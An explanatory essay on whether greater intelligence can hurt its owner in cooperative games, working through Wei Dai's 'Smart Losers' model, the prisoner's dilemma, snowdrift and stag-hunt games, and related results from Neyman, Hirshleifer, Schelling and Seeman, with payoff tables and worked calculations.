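# Can greater intelligence be a disadvantage in games of cooperation, and does that help explain why humans are not more intelligent?

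## What would it mean for intelligence to be a disadvantage?

People differ a good deal in intelligence, and more of it seems useful in almost everything they do. When a heritable trait helps those who have more of it survive and raise children, natural selection tends to spread it. In late 2003 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, asked on a mailing list why humans are not all much smarter. He wrote that intelligence "seems extremely useful, which is what makes our dumbness puzzling" (quoted in Hanson 2003). Part of the answer is that brains use a lot of energy and large heads make births harder. Dai suggested that there is also a social cost of intelligence, meaning a loss that comes from how others respond to a person's ability. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that the known bodily disadvantages, together with the difficulty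 of creating intelligence, might be enough to explain why humans are not smarter.

An extra ability can't make someone worse off when they face a problem alone, unless the ability itself uses up resources, because they can leave it unused and act as a less able person would. But it can make them worse off when other people know about it and adjust their own behaviour before its owner has done anything. A neighbour known for noticing when nobody is checking may find that few people lend him tools, however honest he has been so far.

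### Three games

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff (a number for how well a player does) for every combination of moves. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate. Greater ability helps in many zero-sum games. Robson (2003), in *The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen*, analysed a repeated zero-sum game between one long-lived player, who knows a fact about the world, and a succession of short-lived opponents who do not, and found that sufficiently greater recall brings an advantage. In a non-zero-sum game, the total payoff depends on what the players do, so all can gain or all can lose, and a player has reason to care whether others are willing to cooperate.

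The best known non-zero-sum game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Ordinary trade can have the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own cap, yet both prefer a swap to no swap. In this table and the next two, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. The payoffs here come from the simulations in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012).

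| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| Defect | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player who defects gets 7 rather than 6 against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. Two players who both defect for this reason get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is nevertheless the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

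In the snowdrift game, snow blocks the road and two people sit in a car, each hoping that the other will get out and shovel. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* writes *b* for the benefit of getting home and *c* for the cost of clearing the road, with *b* larger than *c*. A lone shoveller gets *b* − *c*, the passenger who stays warm gets *b*, and two who share the work get *b* − *c*/2 each. McNally and colleagues' numbers have the same order:

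| Snowdrift game | Other shovels | Other stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Stay put | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In one equilibrium, the first person shovels and the second waits, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each shovels with probability 1/4, because against such a partner shovelling and waiting both yield 2.75 on average. Some cooperation therefore occurs even when self-interested players meet only once, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma they never cooperate. *Why humans might help strangers* uses this difference to challenge the common assumption that every social dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma.

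The stag-hunt game is about trust. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag-hunt game | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither player in this game is tempted to exploit a willing partner. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, and both players prefer the stag. But with these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner will turn up is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the chances are even will hunt hare instead, so doubting a partner can leave both players worse off even though neither has done anything wrong.

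### Repeated play and reputation

People deal with each other more than once in most cases, and repetition makes cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma, because players can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs above, a player who defects against such a partner gains 1 in that round (7 instead of 6) and then loses 4 in every later round (2 instead of 6).

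Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. The later losses add up to 4δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the immediate gain of 1 whenever δ is above 0.2. For example, the losses come to 4 at δ = 0.5, so the player does better by cooperating, but only about 0.44 at δ = 0.1, so the player does better by defecting. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions a suggestion that this is why people are more courteous in villages than in cities and tip better in restaurants near home.

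If partners change every time, a cheated partner has no chance to retaliate, so the threat of punishment has to come from strangers who have heard what happened. Reputation therefore deters cheating only when others will hear about it. In Dai's model, the players he calls smart can tell in advance which rounds the others will never hear about.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many patterns between full cooperation and full defection. Players' expectations of each other can decide which equilibrium they reach, and a reputation for cleverness can shift those expectations.

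### Five things that models call intelligence

In this literature, "intelligence" refers to at least five different abilities: better information, deeper reasoning about other players, longer memory, a more exact response to payoffs, and the cognitive ability that tests measure in people. A result about one of them may not hold for the others.

In Dai's model, smart players know a fact that ordinary players do not, and are otherwise the same. They aren't better at arithmetic or at making tools, so we can conclude little from the model alone about a general improvement in thinking.

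Separately, more reasoning about others can either increase or reduce cooperation. Take a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow the argument all the way, each certain that the other will too, earn 2 per round. Real people mostly cooperate until near the end of long games like this. More reasoning can also help. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers the beliefs and desires behind others' behaviour and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. This agent led cooperation to emerge in the paper's evolutionary simulations.

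Memory of past play is often grouped with reasoning about others as strategic sophistication, but its effects are different. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that in an endlessly repeated game between two players, if one player responds only to the last round, the other gains nothing by remembering more. Knight, Harper and colleagues studied larger populations in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), pitting 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other in an evolutionary setting. Strategies with long memories and complicated behaviour outdid many that do well when only two players meet. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), remembering more of a partner's moves raised average cooperation among strategies that track the order of those moves, but not among strategies that only count them.

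Learners can also differ in payoff sensitivity, which is how reliably they switch to the option with the higher payoff. A learner with zero sensitivity ignores payoffs, and one with very high sensitivity almost never picks the worse option. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) reports simulations in which selection raises sensitivity without limit in some social dilemmas but only to a finite value in others, so learners in those games still sometimes pick the worse option.

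A fifth meaning of intelligence is the ability that tests measure in people, which is presumably a mixture of abilities. The economist Eugenio Proto and his co-authors argue that people with higher IQ scores have better working memory and so make fewer mistakes in carrying out their chosen strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. None of the other four meanings quite covers this. McNally and colleagues used a different mixture, the number of neurons in a simulated network, where some neurons compute and others store traces of earlier rounds. More neurons went with less cooperation on average in their prisoner's dilemma but very slightly more in their snowdrift game, so the answer can depend on the game even when the meaning of intelligence is fixed.

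### Three kinds of loss

"Intelligence is a disadvantage" can mean that a more intelligent player earns less than others, that the player earns less than they would if they were less intelligent, or that the group as a whole earns less. These meanings are easy to confuse.

The snowdrift game shows how an ability can help someone who still does worse than their partner. A passenger who correctly foresees that the other will not budge gets out, shovels and earns 2, while the other earns 8. Without that foresight, the passenger might have stayed in the car too and earned 1. An ability can also leave someone better off than others but worse off than they would have been without it. In a hypothetical village, everyone cooperates and earns 6 until one resident becomes known as a clever cheat. General suspicion then lowers everyone else's payoff to 2, while the cheat, who still catches people off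 guard now and then, averages 3. This is more than the other residents earn, but half of what the cheat would have earned by being honest and less clever.

Beating one's partners is a poor guide to doing well overall. Press and Dyson described extortionate strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which guarantee their user a larger share of any gains than the partner gets. In 2012, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament of nineteen strategies. One of the extortionate strategies won the second most head-to-head contests but had the second lowest total score. A related but generous strategy won the fourth fewest contests and had the highest total score.

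In the standard model of natural selection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a type's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its own average score and divided by the average score of the whole population. A type therefore shrinks when it scores below the population average. This makes the first kind of loss the one that matters, provided "others" means the whole population and "earns" means surviving offspring over a whole life, not the result of one unlucky game. In a large population with random meetings, the second kind is nearly the same, because one person's ability hardly changes what thousands of others earn. Without that ability, the person would do about as well as an ordinary player who is otherwise alike.

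An ability can spread even if it makes the whole group worse off. As a crude example, suppose that some ability leads its carriers to defect in one-off prisoner's dilemmas while everyone else cooperates, and that pairs form at random. If carriers make up a share *q* of the population, ordinary players average 6 − 5*q* and carriers average 7 − 5*q*, so carriers are ahead by 1 whatever *q* is. Starting from one per cent, they make up about 1.17 per cent of the next generation. Their share keeps growing while the population's average payoff falls from 6 towards 2. Everyone ends up worse off, but selection never works against the ability. For Dai's proposal to explain why humans are not smarter, then, intelligence has to harm the smart themselves, and the harm has to be large enough to matter against whatever else they gain from it.

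Competition between groups may not favour duller, more trusting people, even if intelligence ruins groups in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the standard reason, which Richard Dawkins named "subversion from within": even where restraint benefits a group, members who lack it do better than their neighbours and multiply inside the group. Under some conditions, though, the harm to the group can outweigh this advantage. In a model that goes back to the biologist John Maynard Smith, pairs of founders each settle a haystack, their descendants play the prisoner's dilemma and breed there for several generations, and then all the haystacks empty into one population. With enough generations before the mixing, two cooperating founders can leave so many descendants that the game between founders becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperation is the best reply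 to cooperation. The clever villager who earns 3 among neighbours on 2 would leave more descendants than those neighbours but fewer than people in villages where everyone earns 6. It is harder to say how often real populations stay apart for long enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* reports that biologists and philosophers still disagree about the level at which selection acts.

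## How can players who spot unobserved rounds end up worse off?

In his message to the mailing list, Dai described a game in which the smarter players do worse. He also put the argument on his website as an undated essay, which readers usually call "Smart Losers". According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he describes it as "Why cleverness could be bad for you: a game where the smarter players lose". His home page still has a heading for "social costs of intelligence".

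### Cooperation among ordinary players

An even number of players meet in round after round, without end. In each round chance divides them into pairs, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| Dai's prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −10, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −10 | 0, 0 |

A player gains only 1 by defecting against a cooperator, as in the cap swap, but the victim gets 12 less than from mutual cooperation. Much of the result depends on the size of that loss.

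The outcome of each pair's game becomes public with probability 1/2. Otherwise only the two players know it. Dai assumes a population so large that the same two people will almost never meet again. There is also no gossip, so the victim of an unpublished defection can't retaliate or warn anyone.

Cooperation can survive if everyone keeps track of everyone else's standing. Under what Dai calls strategy A, all players start in good standing. Anyone who publicly defects against a player in good standing permanently loses good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest.

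Under strategy A, defecting against a player in bad standing doesn't count as an offence, so her punishment continues without anyone having to enforce it. She expects every partner to defect, so she defects too, since cooperating would bring her −10 instead of 0. Her partners face the same choice and have no reason to cooperate with her. From then on, she earns 0 in every round instead of 2.

Suppose an ordinary player, who knows only that the round has a 1/2 chance of being published, considers defecting against a partner in good standing. He gains 1 at once, but if the round is published, everyone finds out and he loses 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, his expected loss is 0.5 × 2 × δ/(1 − δ) = δ/(1 − δ). This is at least as large as the gain of 1 when δ is 1/2 or more, so above that point everyone does best by cooperating.

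The more outcomes stay private, the more patient the players need to be. A discount factor (δ) of 1/3 would be enough if every outcome became public, but it would have to be at least 5/6 if only one in ten did. Planning to defect many times doesn't help either. At δ = 0.9, a player who always cooperates can expect a total present value of 20, while one who defects in every round until caught can expect about 5.5.

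### What the smart players know

Dai then changes the game so that a random-number generator with a hidden pattern decides which outcomes become public. The smart players can recognise the pattern before they choose. Dai also assumes that everyone knows which players are smart.

A smart player has no reason to cooperate in an unpublished round. Defecting gets her 3 instead of 2 if her partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −10 if her partner defects. Her standing stays the same whatever she does. Patience makes no difference, because even someone who cares about the distant future as much as the present would lose nothing later by defecting. In published rounds, defection is certain to be discovered, so she cooperates as long as her good standing is worth more to her than a one-time gain of 1.

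An ordinary player would profit from defecting in the same unpublished rounds, but he cooperates because he can't tell them apart from the published ones. His ignorance therefore makes him safe to deal with even when nobody is watching.

If every player could predict which rounds would be published, they would all cooperate in those rounds and defect in the others, and the average payoff would be 1. When none of them can predict this, the average is 2. Every player would be better off if nobody had the ability, although anyone who had it would still use it.

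### A population with one smart player in five

Dai worked out what an ordinary player gains by defecting against a smart one, but he did not specify the share of smart players or the discount factor. Suppose 20 per cent of the players are smart, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and everyone initially follows strategy A, except that the smart players defect in unpublished rounds.

An ordinary player who meets another ordinary player gets 2. When he meets a smart one, he gets 2 in a published round and −10 in an unpublished one, an average of −4. Since one partner in five is smart, he averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 a round. A smart player who meets an ordinary one gets 2 in a published round and 3 in an unpublished one, an average of 2.5. When she meets another smart player, she gets 2 or 0, an average of 1. Her overall average is 2.2 a round.

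So far the ability is a large advantage, but the ordinary player knows which partners are smart and can work out what they will do. If he defects against a smart partner instead of cooperating, he gets 0 rather than −10 in an unpublished round, where she defects, and 3 rather than 2 in a published round, where she cooperates. The two kinds of round are equally likely, so his expected gain is half of 10 plus half of 1, which is 5.5.

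But defecting also puts his standing at risk, because under strategy A, defecting against a smart player in good standing is an offence like any other. With probability 1/2 he is found out and loses 0.8 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, those later rounds are together worth nine times one round's payoff, so his expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 9, or 3.6. This is less than his gain of 5.5, so he defects, and strategy A is no longer an equilibrium.

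Dai's alternative, strategy B, keeps the same rule but has ordinary players treat every smart player as being in bad standing from the start. The smart players respond by defecting against ordinary ones, but can still cooperate with each other in published rounds. Ordinary players now average 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and smart players average 0.2 × 1, or 0.2.

No player gains by departing from this alone. A smart player who cooperated with an ordinary partner to win their trust would get −10, as would an ordinary player who cooperated with a smart one. Two ordinary players have even more reason to cooperate with each other than they had under A, because defecting still gains 1 but the expected loss is now 7.2. Two smart players in a published round have less to lose by defecting, but the loss still exceeds the gain. Defecting gains 1, and losing the trust of the other smart players lowers the defector's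 payoff by 0.2 in each later round, or 1.8 in all.

A smart player under strategy B therefore earns 1.4 less per round than an ordinary one, and about 1.4 less than she would if she lost the ability and everyone knew it. The population's average is 1.32, instead of the 2 that everyone would earn if there were no smart players. The average would have been even lower, at 1.08, if the ordinary players had put up with exploitation under strategy A, so exclusion isn't the cause of all that loss.

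Ordinary players shun her because they can predict what she would do if they trusted her, though she has done nothing to earn her bad standing. A sincere promise to behave wouldn't help unless she could make it binding.

### How rare and how patient

The example of one in five is convenient, and other shares give quite different results. These are the average payoffs per round at δ = 0.9:

| Share of smart players | A: ordinary | A: smart | Is A an equilibrium? | B: ordinary | B: smart |
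|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.43 | Yes | 1.9 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.2 | No | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | −1 | 1.75 | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | −2.8 | 1.3 | No | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Under strategy B, the ability does the most harm to those who have it when they are rare. When they make up 5 per cent of the population, smart players meet each other so seldom that they can't sustain cooperation even among themselves, because the future value of each other's trust is only 0.45 and a defection gains 1, so they end up with nothing. As their share rises they find more partners, and once they exceed two thirds of the population, they do better than the ordinary players who shun them. If the model describes something real, it shows an obstacle to the ability spreading in the first place, but gives no reason why a population that was already mostly smart would lose it.

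The top row is also awkward for Dai's argument. A new heritable ability starts out rare, and strategy A survives when smart players are rare. An ordinary player would gain 5.5 by defecting against a smart player, but he would expect to lose 7.65 by giving up his good standing, which is worth more when smart players seldom exploit him. So he doesn't defect, and smart players earn more than he does. At this discount factor, strategy A breaks down only when the share of smart players passes about 13 per cent.

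Less patient ordinary players, with δ between 1/2 and about 0.85, can still sustain cooperation among themselves, but strategy A fails if any players are smart, however few. More patient players tolerate more smart players, and with δ above about 0.93, strategy A survives even when a fifth of the players are smart. Patience protects the exploiters because a patient person has more to fear from losing his own good name, which he risks under A whenever he refuses to cooperate with someone whom everyone officially trusts.

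The length of the punishment matters for the same reason. Permanent loss of standing is far harsher than necessary for ordinary players. At δ = 0.9, losing standing for just two rounds lowers a player's expected payoff by 1.71, which is enough to deter a defection that gains 1 but far too little to deter defecting against a smart partner for a gain of 5.5. A community that forgives quickly would therefore stop cooperating with its smart members sooner than one that never forgives, even if it had very few of them.

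### The cost of misplaced trust

The disadvantage can disappear when betrayal hurts the victim less. If Dai's game used the cap swap's payoffs and was otherwise unchanged, an ordinary player who cooperated with a smart one would get 6 half of the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3.5. That is more than the 2 he would get if they always defected against each other.

He is better off being cheated in half of the rounds than refusing to deal with her. When 20 per cent of players are smart, Strategy A is again an equilibrium, with smart players averaging 6.0 and ordinary players 5.5. Strategy B is also an equilibrium, but ordinary players have no reason to want it because they would average only 5.2.

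The same calculation shows how the outcome of Dai's own game depends on what a lone cooperator gets, if his other payoffs, the 20 per cent and the discount factor of 0.9 stay the same. If that payoff is better than −2, ordinary players as a group gain by dealing with the smart. Between −2 and −8, they would be better off excluding the smart, but no single ordinary player gains by being the first to stop cooperating. Strategy A breaks down because individuals abandon it only when the payoff is below −8, and Dai's figure of −10 is not far below that.

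The model applies to dealings where one betrayal wipes out the profit from many honest exchanges, such as sharing a boat with someone who would let you drown. It doesn't fit lending tools to an untrustworthy neighbour, because the lender loses only a few tools and may well go on lending if the neighbour is useful the rest of the time. Dai wondered in his message how often games that fit the model come up in real life, but he gave no estimate.

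### Which rule would people follow?

Dai compared only two of the many possible equilibria in a repeated game. Others involve different lengths of punishment, or different rules about whose defections count. Whether smart players lose therefore depends on which rule a community adopts, and the payoffs alone don't determine that.

The failure of strategy A doesn't automatically lead to B. If ordinary players began to defect against smart ones while everyone still judged reputations by the old rule, half of these defections would become public, and each player caught would lose standing with other ordinary players too. If this went on, ordinary players would soon be punishing each other, and cooperation would gradually disappear from the whole population. Strategy B avoids this only because everyone agrees that defecting against a smart player is no offence, and players need some way to reach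 that agreement.

Dai's own argument for B is that the ordinary players would want it. He points out that even where strategy A is an equilibrium, it is not "coalition-proof", meaning that a group of players could all gain by changing their strategy together. An ordinary player loses an average of 4 in each meeting with a smart player under A and nothing under B, so ordinary players prefer B whatever the share of smart players. With 5 per cent smart players, for instance, they average 1.9 under B and 1.7 under A.

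The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that the prisoner's dilemma illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality. Ordinary players face a similar conflict here, at least while smart players are rare. An ordinary player who shunned the smart players on his own would lose, because the others would count it against him, but ordinary players would all gain if they shunned the smart players together.

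People in a small community who talk to each other daily could plausibly agree on whom to avoid, but the same talk would spread news of cheating, so fewer rounds would be private. Dai's model requires a community that can coordinate on excluding a class of people while half of what its members do to each other stays secret. Both conditions could hold to some degree. But if victims could warn others and be believed, smart players would have fewer safe chances to defect, and ordinary players would have less reason to exclude them.

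### If nobody knew who was smart

The smart players' disadvantage depends even more on public knowledge of who is smart. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, 20 per cent of players are smart and δ is 0.9, but nobody can tell the two types apart. An ordinary player can no longer defect against smart partners alone. If he defects against a random partner, he gains 1 when the partner is ordinary, which happens four times in five, and an average of 5.5 when the partner is smart. His expected gain is 1.9, which is less than the expected loss of standing, still 3.6.

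So he cooperates, strategy A survives, and the smart players earn 2.2 while he earns 0.8. Their ability puts them 1.4 ahead when nobody knows who has it, whereas a player who is shunned for it loses 1.4 a round. If more than about a quarter of the players are smart, strategy A fails here as well, and ordinary players can't fall back on anything like B because they can't exclude people they can't identify.

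The smart players in Dai's game therefore do worse because others know about their ability, and they would gain by hiding it if they could do so easily. They also foresee perfectly which rounds will go unpublished, so their behaviour in those rounds is completely predictable. A player who sometimes misjudged the pattern would risk her reputation each time she defected.

### Uses of intelligence outside the game

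Smart players in Dai's model can use their ability only to cheat safely. In an online comment on the model, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman objected that it has room only for the adversarial use of intelligence, which he considered its main weakness. His *Civil Law and Political Drama* distinguishes two ways people coordinate. One is through plans and contracts, which he holds is how all long-term technical production works. The other is through power over people, the ability to make them act against their own interests.

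He is right about the model. The objection is weaker against Dai's wider proposal, since Dai had conceded to Hanson that intelligence is useful. Whether its social disadvantages could outweigh its uses depends on how large each is, and the example gives a rough idea of what that would require.

Under strategy B, smart players earned 0.2 and ordinary ones 1.6. Suppose that intelligence also gives its owner a benefit in every round that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, such as extra food she gathers by herself. If the benefit is worth more than 1.4, smart players earn more than ordinary ones, even though everyone else still shuns them. That is a large benefit, 70 per cent of what two cooperating players earn. With 5 per cent smart players, the threshold would be 1.9.

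But this assumes that life consists only of Dai's game. Suppose only one situation in ten is like it, and intelligence helps in the other nine. In the population with one smart player in five, a benefit of about 0.16 in each of those nine would make up for the loss of 1.4 in the tenth. The social disadvantage can keep intelligence from increasing only if games of this kind substantially affect who survives and has children, or if the practical benefits of extra intelligence are small.

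Hoffman suggested that the balance varies between societies. He thought groups under strong outside pressure to perform have more use for practical thinking, while a large and stable surplus, such as tax revenue, favours courtiers who compete for patronage. He called this model incomplete and asked others to check it against alternative explanations. It at least fits the arithmetic, since the same ability could be a net gain in one setting and a net loss in another.

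Intelligence can also benefit other people, which might change how they treat smart players. Suppose smart players are so productive that an ordinary player gets an extra payoff whenever he and a smart partner both cooperate. If 20 per cent of players are smart and δ is 0.9, an extra payoff of 2 is just enough to make strategy A an equilibrium again, because each ordinary player now has more to lose by giving up his good standing. But ordinary players as a group would still do better to exclude the smart ones. The extra payoff would have to reach 8 for the gains to make up for the betrayals.

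## In which games can an added ability hurt its owner?

Economists since the 1950s have described other games in which players, like Dai's smart ones, would do better without an ability. In several of these games, nobody cheats or has a reputation to lose. All of them involve at least two people making choices.

An added ability does not hurt someone who decides alone. Suppose a driver can take a short road, which takes 20 minutes in light traffic and 60 in heavy traffic, or a long road, which always takes 35. If light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the short road averages 40 minutes, so he takes the long one. A free and reliable traffic report cuts his average to 27.5 minutes. A report that is wrong 40 per cent of the time doesn't help him, because even after it predicts light traffic, the short road would average 36 minutes. But it doesn't harm him either, since he can ignore it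 and still arrive in 35 minutes.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), he showed that a change to a source of information can never raise a lone player's expected payoff if and only if the change amounts to adding noise.

### A partner who knows too much

Ignoring what you know is only safe in a game if the other players believe that you will ignore it. The following game is a simplified version of one from *Solution Set 13*, worked answers on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's website. Ann decides whether to go into business with Ben. Ben can run the business steadily or gamble on one of two schemes, only one of which works. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff.

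| Ann and Ben | Ben is steady | Ben picks the scheme that works | Ben picks the other scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann joins | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

If Ben can't tell which scheme works, gambling gives him 1.5 on average when Ann joins and 0.15 when she doesn't. Either way, he does better by being steady, so Ann can safely join, and each of them gets 2.

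Suppose Ben learns which scheme works, and Ann knows that he has. He would pick that scheme whether she joined or not. She would get 0 by joining, so she stays out and gets 1. Ben gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than he would have got without the knowledge. He would be willing to promise not to use it, but once Ann had joined he would gain 1 by breaking the promise. Game Theory 101, a teaching website, explains that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible in such cases. Dai's ordinary players are similarly trustworthy because they can't tell which rounds will stay private.

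Ben earns less than he would have without the knowledge, and the pair's total falls from 4 to 1.3.

If Ben had learned about the scheme in secret, Ann would still have joined and he would have earned 3. In *The Positive Value of Information* (1991), Abraham Neyman, a game theorist at the Hebrew University, objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt, which is to compare the equilibria of two different games. The two versions of Ann and Ben's game differ both in what Ben knows and in what Ann knows about him. Neyman argued that the two situations should be compared inside one larger game, where the other players are uncertain which situation holds. He proved that a player who alone gets better information in this larger game can't end up worse off in equilibrium.

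Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Ben knows. Joining gives her an average of 1.2, so she joins, and Ben earns 3 if he knows and 2 if he doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 60 per cent, joining would give her an average of only 0.8, so she stays out, and Ben earns 0.3 if he knows and 0.2 if he doesn't. Ben is better off knowing in both cases, but Ann's suspicion hurts him whether or not he knows.

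Neyman's result means that a new ability can't hurt its owner until others begin to suspect that the owner has it. This doesn't refute Dai, who assumes that everyone knows who the smart players are.

### A forecast that ruins insurance

Everyone can also lose when everyone learns the same thing at once. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that a community should pay nothing for an outsider to tell all its members which of several possible futures would come about.

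Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood, with equal chances for each, and that the dry field will yield 100 sacks of grain and the flooded one none. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each is sure of 50 sacks. But if they learn from a forecast whose field will flood before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. So before the forecast arrives, each has an even chance of 100 sacks or none.

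The average is still 50 sacks, but most people would much rather have 50 for certain. If a farmer values a harvest by its square root, for instance, 50 certain sacks are worth about 7.1 to her and the gamble is worth 5, the same as 25 certain sacks. The forecast then harms her as much as losing half of a certain harvest would.

The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes Hirshleifer's passage and objects that the conclusion goes against common sense and experience. The objection holds when people can act on what they learn. If a day's warning were enough to dig a ditch and save the second field, both farmers would want the forecast, because each would have 100 sacks. The harm arises when the information changes only who gets what. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) identified classes of industries in which public information has positive value and others in which it has negative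 value.

The public forecast hurts both farmers equally, so neither falls behind the other. A private ability to forecast floods is closer to Dai's case. If everyone knew that one farmer had this ability, her neighbours would refuse to insure her, because they would realise that she would sign only when she expected her own field to flood. They could still insure each other, so she would be worse off than they are, unless the ability also helped her protect her crop.

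### The price of being reasonable

An ability can also weaken its owner in bargaining. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that being more intelligent, more skilled in debate or richer than the other side is not always an advantage, and that such qualities "often have a contrary value".

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can insist that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept, and the buyer gains by having limited his own options.

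Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Yale, thought that some people have limits that help them bargain without having to arrange them. A threat of mutual destruction has no effect on an opponent who can't understand it. Others may give aid to a government that can't collect taxes, but would refuse it if the government could. When two people bargain by letter and each can make a binding final offer, one of them may benefit from being out of reach, provided the other knows it, because no letter can then arrive in time to change that person's mind.

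Schelling (1980), in a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, applied the argument to rationality in general. He considered many of its attributes "strategic disabilities" in certain conflicts, particularly when a person can't conceal them. One of his examples is the secret ballot, which takes away a voter's ability to prove how she voted. Threatening her is useless because nobody can find out whether she obeyed.

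In Schelling's bargaining examples, people earn less than they would if they were less able, but their partners gain what they lose. The buyer who can't bind himself to a limit of $16,000 may pay $19,000, and the extra $3,000 goes to the seller. Together they lose only if the deal falls through, as it would if the buyer had bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000. Schelling's cases show that the effect is possible, but he claimed only that it occurs in certain circumstances and did not estimate how common those are.

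### When thinking becomes cheaper

Lior Seeman, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013) whether a player is always better off when computation is easier. Each player's payoff is the reward from the game minus a penalty for the computation that the chosen action requires. A more capable player incurs a smaller penalty for the same computation. This is another meaning of intelligence, perhaps the closest to what people mean when they say that someone finds things easy.

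In his first example, two players receive a large number to factor into primes. A player who factors it gets 1, and one who leaves it to the other gets 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. The first player's computer is too slow to factor the number, while the second player's quantum computer can do it effortlessly. In the only equilibrium, the second player factors the number and gets 1, while the first does nothing and gets 3.

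If the first player also receives a quantum computer, two more equilibria appear. In one he does the work himself, and in the other each player factors with probability 11/13. His payoff is 1 in both. The old equilibrium still exists, so the computer may not hurt him, but he can no longer count on the other player to do the work. Seeman judges an ability by the worst equilibrium its owner might end up in, and by that measure the first player should refuse the computer.

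The second example leaves no doubt about the outcome. The first number is again the row player's payoff.

| Seeman's second game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

The row player gets 1 more from Bottom than from Top whatever the column player does. The column player can see this and chooses Left, so the row player gets 3. If something makes Top worth 2 more to the row player, his payoffs there become 4 and 0, and Top is now always his better choice. The column player sees this and switches to Right, so the row player gets 0. The change raised two of his payoffs in the table and lowered none, but he ends up with 3 less, and the pair's total falls from 4 to 2.

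If the column player had not known about the change, she would have stayed with Left and the row player would have got 4. Seeman accepts Neyman's point that such comparisons involve two different games, but argues that the change in payoffs is the main difference between them and causes all the others.

In Ben's case and in Dai's model, others withdraw because they fear what the able player will do. Seeman's capable players suffer because others rely on them. In another of his examples, two students who can't meet are given ten questions. Both get 1 point for each question that either of them solves. Solving any question takes 0.1 points off the first student's score, but solving any of the last three would take 1.1 off the second student's. The first student solves all ten and gets 9, while the second does nothing and gets 10. If the second student found the last three just as easy, she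 might have to do the work instead.

In these examples, the able player earns less than the partner who can't do the job. This is the comparison that matters for natural selection. But the weak player has an advantage only while capable partners are available, since two players with slow computers would lose 10 each.

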